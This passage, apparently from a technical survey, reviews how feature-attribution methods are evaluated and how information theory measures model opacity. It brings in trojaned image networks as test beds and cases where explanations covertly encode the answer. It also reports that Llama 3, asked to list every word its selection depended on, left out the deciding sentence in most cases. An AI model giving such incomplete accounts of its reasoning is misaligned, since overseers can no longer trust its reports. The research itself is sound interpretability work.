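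Another flaw can make a good map look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, use the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object. Once the tester has deleted it, the remaining pixels contain no information about the answer, but the position of the hole gives the answer away. In bits, the evaluation outcome splits as

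I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where x′ is the altered picture, C the class and M the shape of the deleted area. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. In this example it is 0. The second term is 1 bit and the third is 0, because anyone can read the hole's shape off the picture. The retrained network therefore loses no accuracy, and the good map fails.

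Rong and colleagues replace the removed pixels with noisy estimates that make the shape of the removed region hard to detect. They found that retraining then made little difference, so their test, ROAD, omits it and takes 43 seconds instead of 100 minutes. ROAD also gives more consistent results. Under the older procedure, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of three methods when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important were. Under ROAD, it ranked first in both cases. But ROAD is also biased toward blur, which improved its scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

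### Comparing maps that keep equal amounts of text

Some deletion tests for language models use the size of each credit as well as the ranking. In a test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each word has a credit sᵢ between 0 and 1. The tester keeps the word with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. Let D be the distance between the model's new probabilities for the next token and the original ones, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. The sufficiency score is

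max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀.

A map that gives every word a credit of 1 keeps the whole text, so D = 0 and the score is a perfect 1, even though the map doesn't single out any word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much this matters using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of film reviews.

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Original sufficiency score |
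|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random credits | 80 | 0.132 |

Random credits beat integrated gradients because they kept more than four times as many words in the input. A companion score, comprehensiveness, removes each word with probability sᵢ and is higher when the output changes more, so high credits inflate it too.

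The correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, π. For each map, the tester finds the power α for which

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words, and uses sᵢ^α in place of sᵢ. Suppose one map gives four words credits of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The first keeps 30 percent of the words on average and the second 75 percent. With α = 4.6, the second map's credits become about 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, which also keep 30 percent. The order of the words is the same as before. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

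After the correction, random credits had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested, at 0.427 and 0.365, against 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods. On comprehensiveness, however, random credits beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper and which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depended on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with much higher scores than the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on that model, and only one method does worse than random credits.

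The methods outperformed randomly assigned credits only when the test kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test's validity remains a problem because zeroed embeddings still don't occur in real text.

### Planting a known cause

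A researcher can train a network so that the correct attribution is known in advance, rather than inferring it from deletions. Casper and colleagues (2023) used trojaned image networks, which have learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever a small trigger appears in the picture. Because the trigger causes that answer, a faithful map should highlight the trigger. They tested 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library, and measured the average absolute difference between each map and a correct map with values of 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

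Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map. Occlusion did better, perhaps partly because its sliding square is well suited to finding a compact patch.

The comparison with a blank map is harsh, because a map can show the trigger clearly and still score worse. Suppose the trigger covers 400 of a picture's 10,000 pixels. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those pixels, so its average error is 0.04. A map that gives 1 to every trigger pixel and 0.05 to all the others makes the trigger obvious, but its average error is 0.048. A map that highlights only one trigger pixel beats the blank one. Another problem is that the correct map marks the whole trigger, although the network may need only part of it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that maps spread credit over irrelevant pixels than that people could not use them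 to find the trigger.

### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often run several methods and look for agreement because they have no correct answer to compare with. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets.

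The amount of disagreement between methods varied widely. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. On news articles, LIME's correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. For a network that predicts criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants.

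Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report results by dataset and pair of methods, without a pooled median. A pooled median would be hard to interpret because it would mix rankings of patches, pixels, words and table columns.

Attribution methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second contribution, so a practitioner who knew which they needed could discard half the methods. In Krishna and colleagues' survey, however, 86 percent of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or expressed no idea how to choose. Sarpong and Commey also note that adversaries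 can deliberately produce misleading maps while barely changing the prediction.

### SHAP inside a language model

Agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Many of these units respond to a recognisable idea.

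Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with these units as the input features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP to assign each unit credit for the probe's output, averaged over many reviews. They then raised each unit's activation inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main test covered 116 units that were active in at least 5 percent of reviews and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

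The table shows rank correlations between the credits and the measured effects. Importance compares sizes and ignores signs, while direction takes the signs into account. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear, raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
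| Small network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP weakly indicated which units mattered, but not which way they pushed the model. On the small network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Anyone who took these correlations as confirmation would have been far too confident about how well the methods agreed with GPT-2.

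In the linear case, the failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation. A unit's average credit is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is largely random. The sign of the average credit is therefore largely random too, even though the sign of the weight did predict direction. This is more a problem with averaging signed credits over many reviews than with SHAP itself.

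Credits for individual sentences predicted the direction of effects better than averaged credits did, but still not reliably. Among units active in the sentence, their correlations with the effect of removing a unit were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for averaged credits. Part of the remaining gap may come from the design, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions changed GPT-2, and credits can be exactly right about a probe but wrong about GPT-2. The results also come from one model, one layer and one task, and in smaller tests with 20 units at a time, no correlation remained significant after correction.

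In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of 100 sentences by editing them, so they knew what had caused each change. They measured how often a unit whose activation had changed received more credit than one whose activation had not, where guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletion cases. They suggest that a deletion shifts many units slightly, each by too little to detect. High credit may therefore help locate an influence, but low credit across all units is weak evidence that there was none.

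## Attribution measured in bits

Most attribution methods give credit in the units of the model's output, such as log-odds, so a credit of 1.6 from a lending model isn't comparable to the same credit from an image classifier. Some methods use information theory instead, and a few of these score each feature in bits. Many measures of a whole model's opacity also use bits, so these few methods come closest to connecting attribution with an aggregate measure. But the bits can measure information about different things, and the number of bits can depend on how a researcher counts them.

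### Blocking information with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, estimate how much information each region of a picture supplies by finding out how much noise the network can tolerate there. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), leaves the trained network's weights unchanged and adds noise partway through it. Let R be the activations at the chosen layer. Instead of R, the next layer receives

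Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R, and λ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation. Where λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged. Where λ is 0, the next layer receives only noise.

For each picture, the method searches for a mask that blocks as much as possible without spoiling the prediction. It minimises

classification loss + β × (information that Z contains about R),

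where β sets the price of information. The search starts with almost everything passing through and takes ten steps with ten noisy copies each, so one map requires 100 runs of the network. A faster version trains a second network to predict the mask.

The exact amount of information depends on the distribution of Z over all pictures, which is too complex to compute. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution in which the activations are independent. This substitution can only raise the average, so the result is an upper bound on the mutual information between R and Z. For an activation r standard deviations from its mean, the contribution in bits is

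[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1) / 2] / ln 2.

An activation contributes 0 bits at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, it contributes 1.18 bits if it is two standard deviations from the mean and 0.46 bits if it is at the mean. The method adds up the contributions at each location and enlarges the grid of totals to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got almost none.

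The same formula grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so an activation that passes without noise would count as infinitely many bits. The map therefore measures a noisy version of the network, and the totals depend on β. In a test on the image network ResNet-50, raising β a hundredfold cut the measured information to about a thirteenth, while accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent. Comparing totals between models or inputs makes sense only with matching choices of β and layer, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for such comparisons. The total also counts shared information more than once, because the bound treats the activations as independent.

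### What zero bits guarantees

If a region has zero bits, the later layers receive only noise from it, so the network can reach its prediction without that region. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. In the saturation example, where the output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both features are 1, either feature alone produces the full output. A search could keep one and give the other zero bits, although the network normally adds both. The same can happen in a picture with several copies of the same object.

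The search is also given the class to preserve. The original ResNet-50 classified 76 percent of pictures correctly, but with fitted masks at a middle value of β it classified 98 percent correctly, because the masks had removed evidence against the right class. For a picture the network normally gets wrong, the map therefore explains the right answer rather than the one the network gave.

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten older methods on two convolutional networks, using two tests in which a higher score is better. In the deletion test, they replaced tiles of each picture, starting once with the highest-credited tiles and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves. In the box test, they took as many top-ranked pixels as there were in a box around the object and measured the share that fell inside the box.

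| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random credits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The differences between the last two rows on the deletion test mean little, because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on that test but ran the older methods with their inventors' settings. IBA's lead on the box test is large, but a map can locate an object that the network did not rely on. The comparison also reflects the field as it was in 2020.

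### Moving the bottleneck to the input

IBA's maps are blurry because they start as a coarse grid at a hidden layer. Moving the noise closer to the input would sharpen them, but the normal approximation gets worse there and overestimates the information more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, show this with a photograph of a broom, which disappears from the map as the bottleneck moves to the earliest layer. Their method, InputIBA, avoids the problem in three steps:

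1. Run IBA at a deep layer, where the approximation is reasonable.
2. Find a noise mask for the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations at that deep layer.
3. Use this mask as a prior estimate of where the information is, and repeat the trade-off between information and prediction on the pixels themselves.

InputIBA scored 0.476 on a measure that rises with credit inside the object's box and falls with credit outside it, compared with 0.356 for IBA and 0.155 for integrated gradients. InputIBA took 24 seconds to produce one map. It also worked on a recurrent network that processes film reviews, where IBA had given high scores to every word. In the remove-and-retrain test, Grad-CAM did slightly better until Zhang and colleagues blurred the InputIBA maps, which removed the difference. This fits the later finding by Song and colleagues that blurred maps do better on this test.

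The sharper maps, however, are no longer in bits, because they show the final mask, whose values run from 0 to 1. The information term in the calculation also means something different now, because it is relative to the mask from step 2. If that mask lets a pixel through completely, the formula gives the pixel zero bits, no matter how much of it the final mask lets through.

Related methods for transformers, the architecture of current language models, don't report bits either. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) trains masks that replace hidden states of BERT-based language models with a learned baseline, to find which states the prediction depends on. Murphy and Shrestha also tested Reveal-IG on the image transformer ViT-B/16, where it came first or second on every measure. For tabular data, they time the narrowing of its distributions so that every column loses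 the same fraction of its entropy at each stage. Entropy therefore determines the path, but the credits are still shares of the model's average output.

### Keeping the fewest features

Another approach asks how few features are enough to keep the output stable. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep a set S of features, fill in the others at random, and call the altered input y. The distortion is half the average squared change in the output, and the rate is the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

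D(S) = E[½ (F(x) − F(y))²]

R(ε) = the smallest |S| for which D(S) ≤ ε.

In the two-coin example from the opening section, the output is 1 only if both coins land heads. If both did, the distortion is 0.375 with no coin kept, 0.25 with one and 0 with two, so a perfect explanation needs both coins. If both landed tails, either coin alone is enough. The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from lossy compression, but the rate here is a number of features rather than bits, so a yes-or-no answer and a ten-digit number each count as one.

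Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, even approximately. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times too large. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1, even a small α that would improve on d only modestly. This worst-case result is based on networks built to represent logic circuits. For ordinary networks, they give each feature a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. This trade-off resembles IBA's, but it penalises the size of the mask instead of the information that passes through it. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model.

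### Masks that give away the answer

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, bring mutual information into the choice of features. Their method, L2X, trains a network called the selector to pick k features for each input so that the picked features X_S carry as much information as possible about the model's response Y. Computing this information directly is impractical, so a second network, the predictor, learns to guess the response from the picked features, with all the others set to zero. If Q is the probability that the predictor gives to the actual response, then

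I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X_S)].

The two networks train together to raise this lower bound, which increases as the guesses improve. Once trained, the selector explains an input in a single pass, whereas Kernel SHAP needs thousands of runs of the model. The selector ranks the features but doesn't give an amount of information for each.

Joint training has a serious flaw, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of which features to keep. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. When L2X kept only one pixel per picture, the predictor still classified 96 percent of the digits correctly. One pixel's brightness is not enough to identify a digit, but the selector had processed the whole picture and picked a pixel whose position encoded the answer. A choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits,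 and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on pictures with randomly hidden pixels, so it cannot learn the selector's code. EVAL-X identified 11.4 percent of digits from the pixels L2X selected, about the same as guessing. They also used this kind of predictor to train a new selector, REAL-X, and EVAL-X identified 86.7 percent of digits from its pixels. When two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last at 3.57.

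An explanation can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label copies a if c is heads and b if c is tails, with a 10 percent error rate. The explanation shows a in the first case and b in the second, but never c. The value of a alone predicts the label 70 percent of the time and carries 0.12 bits about it. A reader who knows how the explanation picks coins can infer c from which coin is shown, which raises the accuracy to 90 percent and the information to 0.53 bits.

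Puli and colleagues therefore say that an explanation encodes if its selection of features provides information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. They measure this extra information as a conditional mutual information. REAL-X also fails by this standard. In pictures where a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label, REAL-X could select only one patch, and it always selected the relevant animal and never the colour.

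Explanations written by the language model Llama 3 had the same fault. The model received short reviews that used one adjective for the day and another for the film, and some reviews ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Its instructions were to list every word its selection depended on. In over 70 percent of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

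*Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that evaluators that retrain on masked inputs, such as remove-and-retrain, can learn these codes and score them highly. Ordinary attribution methods aren't trained jointly with a predictor, but *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found that their masks can also carry information, most consistently when the label depended on an exclusive-or of features. IBA leaves less room for a code because the network that receives the noisy activations never trains on the masks, although the masks still depend on the target class.

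### Dividing mutual information among features

To give every feature a number of bits that adds up to a meaningful total, researchers can define a game in which the value of a set of features is the information it carries about Y:

v(S) = I(X_S; Y).

The empty set has value 0 and the full set has value I(X; Y), so the Shapley values of this game sum to I(X; Y). In the example with two coins, each coin provides 0.31 bits on its own and adds 0.50 bits when the other is already known. Averaging over the two orders gives each coin 0.41 bits, and together they account for the full 0.81 bits. No feature can have a negative value, since adding a feature never reduces the mutual information.

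Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, connect this game to a model's performance. Their method, SAGE, sets the value of a set to the reduction in the model's average loss when it can use those features:

v(S) = (loss of the average prediction) − (loss when the model knows only X_S).

SAGE values treat absent features as unknown by conditioning on the present ones. If the loss is cross-entropy, −log₂ of the probability given to the true label, and the model's probabilities are exactly right, then the value of a set of features, v(S), equals the mutual information between those features and the label, I(X_S; Y). SAGE values are averages of Shapley values for the loss on single records. A bank could therefore divide the loss on each applicant among the applicant's features, in bits, and average the results to get figures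 for the whole model.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that conditioning in SAGE can give credit to features the model never uses, as it can with single predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's own software uses replacement instead, as SHAP does. They acknowledge that this makes the values reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

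### Information about the label or about the output

Y is the true label in SAGE and the model's response in L2X, and these two definitions can give very different numbers of bits. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the only feature matches it 80 percent of the time. A calibrated model gives the matching label a probability of 80 percent, and an overconfident model gives it 99 percent.

| Quantity, in bits | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
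|---|---|---|
| Information in the feature about the true label | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SAGE value of the feature | 0.28 | −0.34 |
| Information about a response drawn from the model's probabilities, as in L2X | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Information about the model's yes-or-no decision | 1 | 1 |

The top row describes the data and does not depend on either model. SAGE matches it only for the cautious model. The overconfident model incurs such a large loss when it is wrong that its feature gets a negative value, although both models make the same decisions. Those decisions always follow the feature, so the feature provides the full 1 bit of information about them even though it often doesn't match the label.

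Puli and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether an explanation is about the data or the model, then drawing the labels from the population in the first case and from the model's probabilities in the second. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues interpret L2X in terms of information under two strict conditions, that the model's probabilities are the true ones and that the predictor is exact. Someone interested only in the model's response doesn't need true probabilities, but still needs an accurate predictor for the bound to be tight.

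Bits can also measure the uncertainty in a model's prediction for one case. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides the conditional entropy of a single output among the features. If a bank's model gives the average applicant a 10 percent risk of default, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives a particular applicant a 50 percent risk, the entropy is 1 bit, so this applicant's features have together added 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A lender could use each feature's share to decide which missing document to request. However, this uncertainty is about whether the applicant will default, and an engineer who knew every detail of the model would still have it.

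## Opacity as an observer's remaining uncertainty

The bank's risk staff want to predict what the model will decide, which is a different problem from predicting whether an applicant will default. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) measures a user's uncertainty about the model's prediction in bits, using the conditional entropy H(ŷ | u), where ŷ is the prediction and u is what that user already knows or notices about the case. The lower the entropy, the more explainable the model is to that user.

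Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, measure how much an explanation e helps the same user:

I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e).

### What an explanation is worth to one user

Suppose an employee looks only at whether an applicant has missed a payment. The model's decisions on 100 applicants are as follows:

| Missed a payment | High card use | Applicants | Declined |
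|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 30 |

The model declines 45 of the 100 applicants, so a person who knows only that rate has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about each decision. The model declines 10 percent of applicants without missed payments, which leaves the employee with 0.47 bits, and 80 percent of those with missed payments, which leaves 0.72 bits. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so the employee's average uncertainty, H(ŷ | u), is 0.60 bits.

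Now the bank also tells the employee each applicant's card use. The decision is then certain for 70 applicants and 50/50 for the other 30, so 0.30 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The explanation has reduced this employee's uncertainty by 0.30 bits. It would reduce uncertainty by 0.39 bits for a person who knows nothing about the applicants, and not at all for a colleague who already checks card use. L2X also picks features for their information about the model's response, but it does not capture these differences because it does not condition on what the user knows.

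Jung and Nardelli limit an explanation to a small number of features and look for the set that gives the most information. If the features are normally distributed, and both the model and u are linear in them, the best set is the one that, together with u, predicts ŷ with the smallest error variance. Cutting that variance to a quarter corresponds to one bit of information. The method requires a value of u for every training case, from either the user or an assumption about the user. In one example, the model predicts the brightness of one pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki, and they assume that a user experienced with images would look at the average brightness of nearby pixels.

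Both formulas also assume that the user interprets u correctly. Suppose the employee has the pattern backwards and expects the model to decline 80 percent of applicants without missed payments and 10 percent of those with them. The employee's average surprise, −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual decision, is then 2.4 bits, four times H(ŷ | u). The entropy is therefore the least uncertainty a person with this knowledge could have, and real users may have much more.

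### Constant models and coin flips

People associate understanding with prediction. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. The sample was small, and the answers don't show that predictability was all they meant.

A model that declines everybody has H(ŷ | u) = 0 for every user, so it counts as perfectly transparent. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues train models to have low entropy as well as low error. Take a linear model with one feature, where the feature and the label each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, each bit by which the user's uncertainty has to fall halves the model's slope:

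| Required fall in uncertainty | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 bit | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 bits | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the model gives everyone the same prediction, which carries no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present this result as a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. A model that repeats the user's guess also has zero entropy.

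They also trained a decision tree to detect offensive tweets, for a user who looks for five common words. The tree was 92.9 percent accurate when the user's uncertainty was limited to 2 bits. But a yes-or-no output has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the limit restricted only the tree's depth.

For continuous outputs, H(ŷ | u) also depends on the units. Recording a risk as a percentage instead of a fraction adds 6.6 bits. The value of an explanation doesn't depend on the units because the extra bits cancel in the subtraction.

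A model that flips a fair coin for each applicant is the opposite of the constant model. Anyone who knows the rule understands it completely, yet H(ŷ | u) is 1 bit. *Perceived System Predictability* distinguishes epistemic from aleatory predictability, terms that usually separate missing knowledge from chance. The entropy combines the two, so a high value does not always mean the observer has something left to learn.

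### Predicting without knowing how

A user may also predict a model's behaviour without knowing how it works. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes imaginary self-driving cars, one of which performs worse as roads get more winding. A simple curve predicts its performance well, and a passenger could use the curve without knowing anything about the car's software. The paper argues that this kind of prediction matters more than explaining behaviour afterwards, so if a delivery robot fails, the key question is whether people could have anticipated the failure.

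That is reasonable for deciding when to use a robot, but it does not make the robot transparent in Humphreys's sense. The passenger still doesn't know the steps that lead from the camera image to the steering, and the curve may become inaccurate when the roads or the software change.

One response is to measure uncertainty about something other than the output. Control engineers already use "opacity" this way. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the conditional entropy of a secret, given an observer's partial observations. The secret can be a fact about the system's past or current state. The designers want high entropy because they are protecting confidential information. Replacing the secret with a fact about a network's internal state would give a measure of ignorance about the mechanism,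 but this measure fails when the observer can see everything.

### A network with public weights

The weights and input of a deterministic network determine its output and every activation inside it. For an observer who has both, the conditional Shannon entropy of these values is zero, so no uncertainty about the computation remains. People still call such networks opaque, even when all the weights are published.

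Explanations also have no value by this measure. An observer with the weights and the input could compute any attribution from them, so I(e; ŷ | u) = 0. Integrated gradients would therefore give the engineers zero bits of information, even though they used it to find the flaw in the molecule network.

Shannon's formulas give these results because they put no limit on the observer's computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the training algorithm have short descriptions, so classical information theory seems to imply that the trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues consider this conclusion clearly wrong.

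The gap between limited and unlimited observers can be enormous. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only k, because the seed determines everything else. But if secure generators exist, as modern cryptography assumes, no observer with a feasible amount of computation and no seed can predict the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that its entropy for such an observer is at least

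n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the tiny advantage that any feasible test has in telling the string from true randomness. With a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output, the two entropies would be 128 bits and almost a million.

Finzi and colleagues separate this apparent noise from structure that the observer could learn. Their measure of this structure, epiplexity, is the length of the program that gives the observer the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the remaining surprise. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so studying it would not help the observer. Two models could therefore leave an observer with the same number of unpredictable bits even if the observer had learned much more about one than the other.

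### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. A rule f takes X and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

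H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the rules receive no input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The definition requires that the observer can always choose to ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

The standard example is an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text. But if V contains only rules for understanding ordinary language, the encrypted message carries almost no usable information. Decrypting it increases the usable information without adding Shannon information.

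The same is true of the model from the opening section that returns 1 when two coins differ. Suppose the observer can only use rules that add up a score for each coin and turn the total into a probability. The best such rule always predicts 50 percent, so H_V is 1 bit and the coins provide no usable information. If somebody else checks whether the coins match and tells the observer, the observer has 1 bit of usable information and no uncertainty left. Similarly, an attribution can help an engineer who has a model's public weights, because it gives the result of a computation that the engineer could not do unaided.

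### Choosing the observer

Opacity now depends on V. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon information, and the network with public weights again has zero opacity. Adding rules to V can lower H_V but never raise it.

H_V is also 0 bits for a much smaller V that includes running the network, because an engineer with a computer can run it on an applicant's record and learn the decision. An engineer who has to predict the decision by reading the weights may have no better rule than the overall rejection rate, which leaves 0.99 bits in the earlier example. Neither figure is the network's true opacity, and reporting either is meaningless without stating what the observer is allowed to do.

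An observer's uncertainty also depends on whether they are predicting outputs from inputs or inputs from outputs. Xu and colleagues point out that some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. An engineer might therefore be certain of the output for any given input but still be unable to find an input that produces a particular output. A lender that tests applicants one at a time has to predict outputs, while an auditor searching for a record that triggers a certain error has to work backwards from the output.

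In practice, researchers estimate usable information by training an observer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, 2022) train one copy of a language model to predict labels from the input and another to predict them from a blank input. They then compare the probabilities the two copies give to the correct label on new examples. Of the four models they tested on judging how one sentence relates to another, BART-base extracted the most information from the same text and GPT2-small the least.

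The observers agreed fairly well about which examples in this task were difficult, with correlations above 0.80 between their scores. In a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. The difficulty of an example therefore depends partly on the observer, and more so in some tasks than in others.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the difficulty of datasets, so they used correct labels. To measure opacity, a researcher would train the observer to predict the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. A poorly trained observer would make the model look more opaque than it is. By the tenth round of training, the observers in the sentence task extracted less information than at any earlier point because they had become less certain of the right labels. Their accuracy had barely dropped.

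The formula also assumes that the observer has already found the best rule in V. It does not count the time or examples needed to find that rule, which may be most of the difficulty for a new member of the risk staff.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Under Jung and Nardelli's formula, no explanation provides more information about the model's answer than the answer itself. Telling the employee "declined" provides the full 0.60 bits. An attribution that satisfies completeness can also provide all 0.60 bits, because anyone who knows the baseline output can add the credits to it and get the score.

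Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, try to exclude this kind of value from their measure of written explanations. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", a sentence saying that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator explains nothing. They call such a sentence B and measure what the real explanation R adds to it:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B).

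They estimate both terms with language models trained to predict the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, their measure gave restatements low scores, while two older measures gave them high scores. The older measures use prediction accuracy, as Normalized Simulatability Gain does. Their measure and the two older ones all ranked explanations written by people highest.

However, positive scores are possible only because the trained models that act as observers are not certain which part of B is the answer. An observer that could always pick it out would have no uncertainty left, so every explanation would score zero. Chen and colleagues also note that an explanation can get a positive score for supporting a wrong answer, so the measure does not replace a check on accuracy.

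### Reading a language model's reasoning

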